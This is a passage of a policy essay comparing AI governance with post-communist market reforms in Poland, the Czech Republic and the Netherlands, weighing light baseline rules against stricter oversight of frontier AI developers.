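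Light baseline rules for AI could also produce early winners. A large developer that complies easily with a disclosure law gets legal certainty, a reputation for responsibility and perhaps protection from stricter state laws. It then has a reason to defend that law and oppose the next one. OpenAI wants to turn the existing state laws into a single national standard, which fits Hellman's pattern, but a company that doesn't want to block reform might also prefer one law to several.

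This is a reason to doubt plans that begin with light terms and leave stricter ones for later, unless the first law contains the next step. Congress could, for example, make light federal terms lapse after three years unless it replaced them sooner. Developers would then have to bargain over the stricter terms instead of just defending the existing ones.

### When both sides are weak

Börzel has already published work linking transition to governance networks. She studied countries in southern and eastern Europe that had to adopt a large body of EU law, much of it on the environment. Their governments were short of money, staff and expertise, so she expected them to seek help from companies and campaign groups, but she found few such networks. She attributed this to what she called double weakness. The states were too weak to make credible threats and feared that business would capture them,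 while most companies and campaign groups had too few resources to offer much help.

Börzel's finding counts against the hope that self-governance grows naturally where the state does little, but it applies to AI only in part. Governments are weak in technical knowledge, but frontier developers have more money and expertise than almost any private organisation she studied. Networks have formed in AI, so the more likely failure is that developers dominate them. Campaign groups, universities and nonprofit evaluators are closer to the weak private actors in her cases. Publicly funding these groups could do more to balance the networks than another meeting between officials and developers.

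The Dutch energy transition was much closer to metagovernance. From 2001, the Dutch government brought energy companies, researchers and environmental groups together to agree on long-term goals and try out ways of reaching them, an approach policymakers called transition management. Established companies had a lot of influence, and the head of Shell in the Netherlands chaired the main task force. The researchers Florian Kern and Adrian Smith warned in 2008 that these companies could capture the programme, and a new government dropped it after 2010. The experiments may have taught the participants something useful, but the programme had no way to make companies give up profitable fossil fuels. An AI network with the same design would have no way to make developers give up a profitable model.

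### Testing the comparison

Poland combined compulsory disclosure with a regulator able and willing to act on it, and this lesson seems the most likely to apply to AI. How well it applies depends on six differences between AI developers and newly privatised firms.

The Prague stock exchange listed almost 1,700 companies at its peak, while perhaps ten companies train frontier models. Poland's securities commission reduced its workload by concentrating on brokers and custodian banks, whose licences it could revoke. Licensed evaluators would play a similar part in AI, but there are few enough developers for officials to examine them directly. The small number weakens the case for relying on general terms and favours closer supervision. It also makes each developer harder to punish, because stopping a leading AI company would have national consequences, whereas losing one broker hardly affects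 an economy.

Reformers after 1989 could see working stock exchanges, accounting rules and bankruptcy courts in other countries, and Poland also had a commercial code from 1934 to revive. Even so, Kraakman and Black thought that a borrowed statute could fail where the surrounding institutions were missing. For the most serious AI risks, nobody yet has a proven method to borrow. This strengthens the case for baseline rules, because officials cannot sensibly require a technique that nobody has invented. Legislators have less reason to leave incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent audits open, because they can copy these from other industries.

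A stock market also produces evidence of its own failures. By March 1996, surveyed brokers and fund managers ranked the Czech market below the Polish and Hungarian ones, ahead only of Russia's. Companies were leaving the exchange, and none were raising money on it. The Czech government could see that its terms were too weak and began to tighten them that year. No market price tracks the biological risk from an AI model. A model with poor safeguards can sell well for years before someone misuses it, and investors may reward its developer for releasing it quickly. This considerably weakens the case for baseline rules, because the state cannot rely on results to learn that its terms are too loose. The same problem is a reason to choose terms that produce evidence, such as compulsory tests by outsiders.

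The harm was also different. Tunnelling mostly hurt investors, who lost money that a court or a later government could in principle have returned. The transitions as a whole may have done graver harm. Life expectancy among Russian men fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994, though researchers still disagree about how much the economic reforms contributed. But reformers could at least repair a bad securities law after the damage became visible, whereas governments could not reverse an engineered epidemic or the theft of model weights. This weakens the case for letting developers decide how much risk is acceptable, and it supports a legal minimum and a power to stop a release, even within a system that otherwise relies on baseline rules.

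The European Union gave many reformers a reason to persist. Candidates for membership had to adopt its laws and show that they could apply them, so a government that wanted to join could not easily give in to its early winners. This helps explain why Poland and the Czech Republic eventually did better than Russia, but not the gap between the two, since both wanted to join and did so in 2004.

No outside body can offer the United States anything comparable in return for good AI rules. Access to the European market puts some pressure on American developers, but it does not bind Congress or the president. The lack of such an incentive weakens the case for light rules that depend on later governments to enforce and improve them. A detailed statute would have the same problem, since a hostile administration could also refuse to enforce it. Lawmakers could partly compensate by letting states enforce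 the rules too, or by funding the regulator with industry fees that do not depend on the annual budget.

Finally, economic reform took years, so officials had time to correct some of their mistakes. The Czech securities law took effect in January 1993, but the country didn't create an independent commission until April 1998. OpenAI went from its first model rated High in cybersecurity to its first rated Critical in about seven months. At that speed, a detailed command could be obsolete before officials finished consulting on it, which strengthens the case for baseline rules over detailed commands. It also weakens the case for starting with light rules and tightening them after something goes wrong. The five-year Czech delay cost investors a great deal of money, and an equally slow correction in AI would come several generations of models too late.
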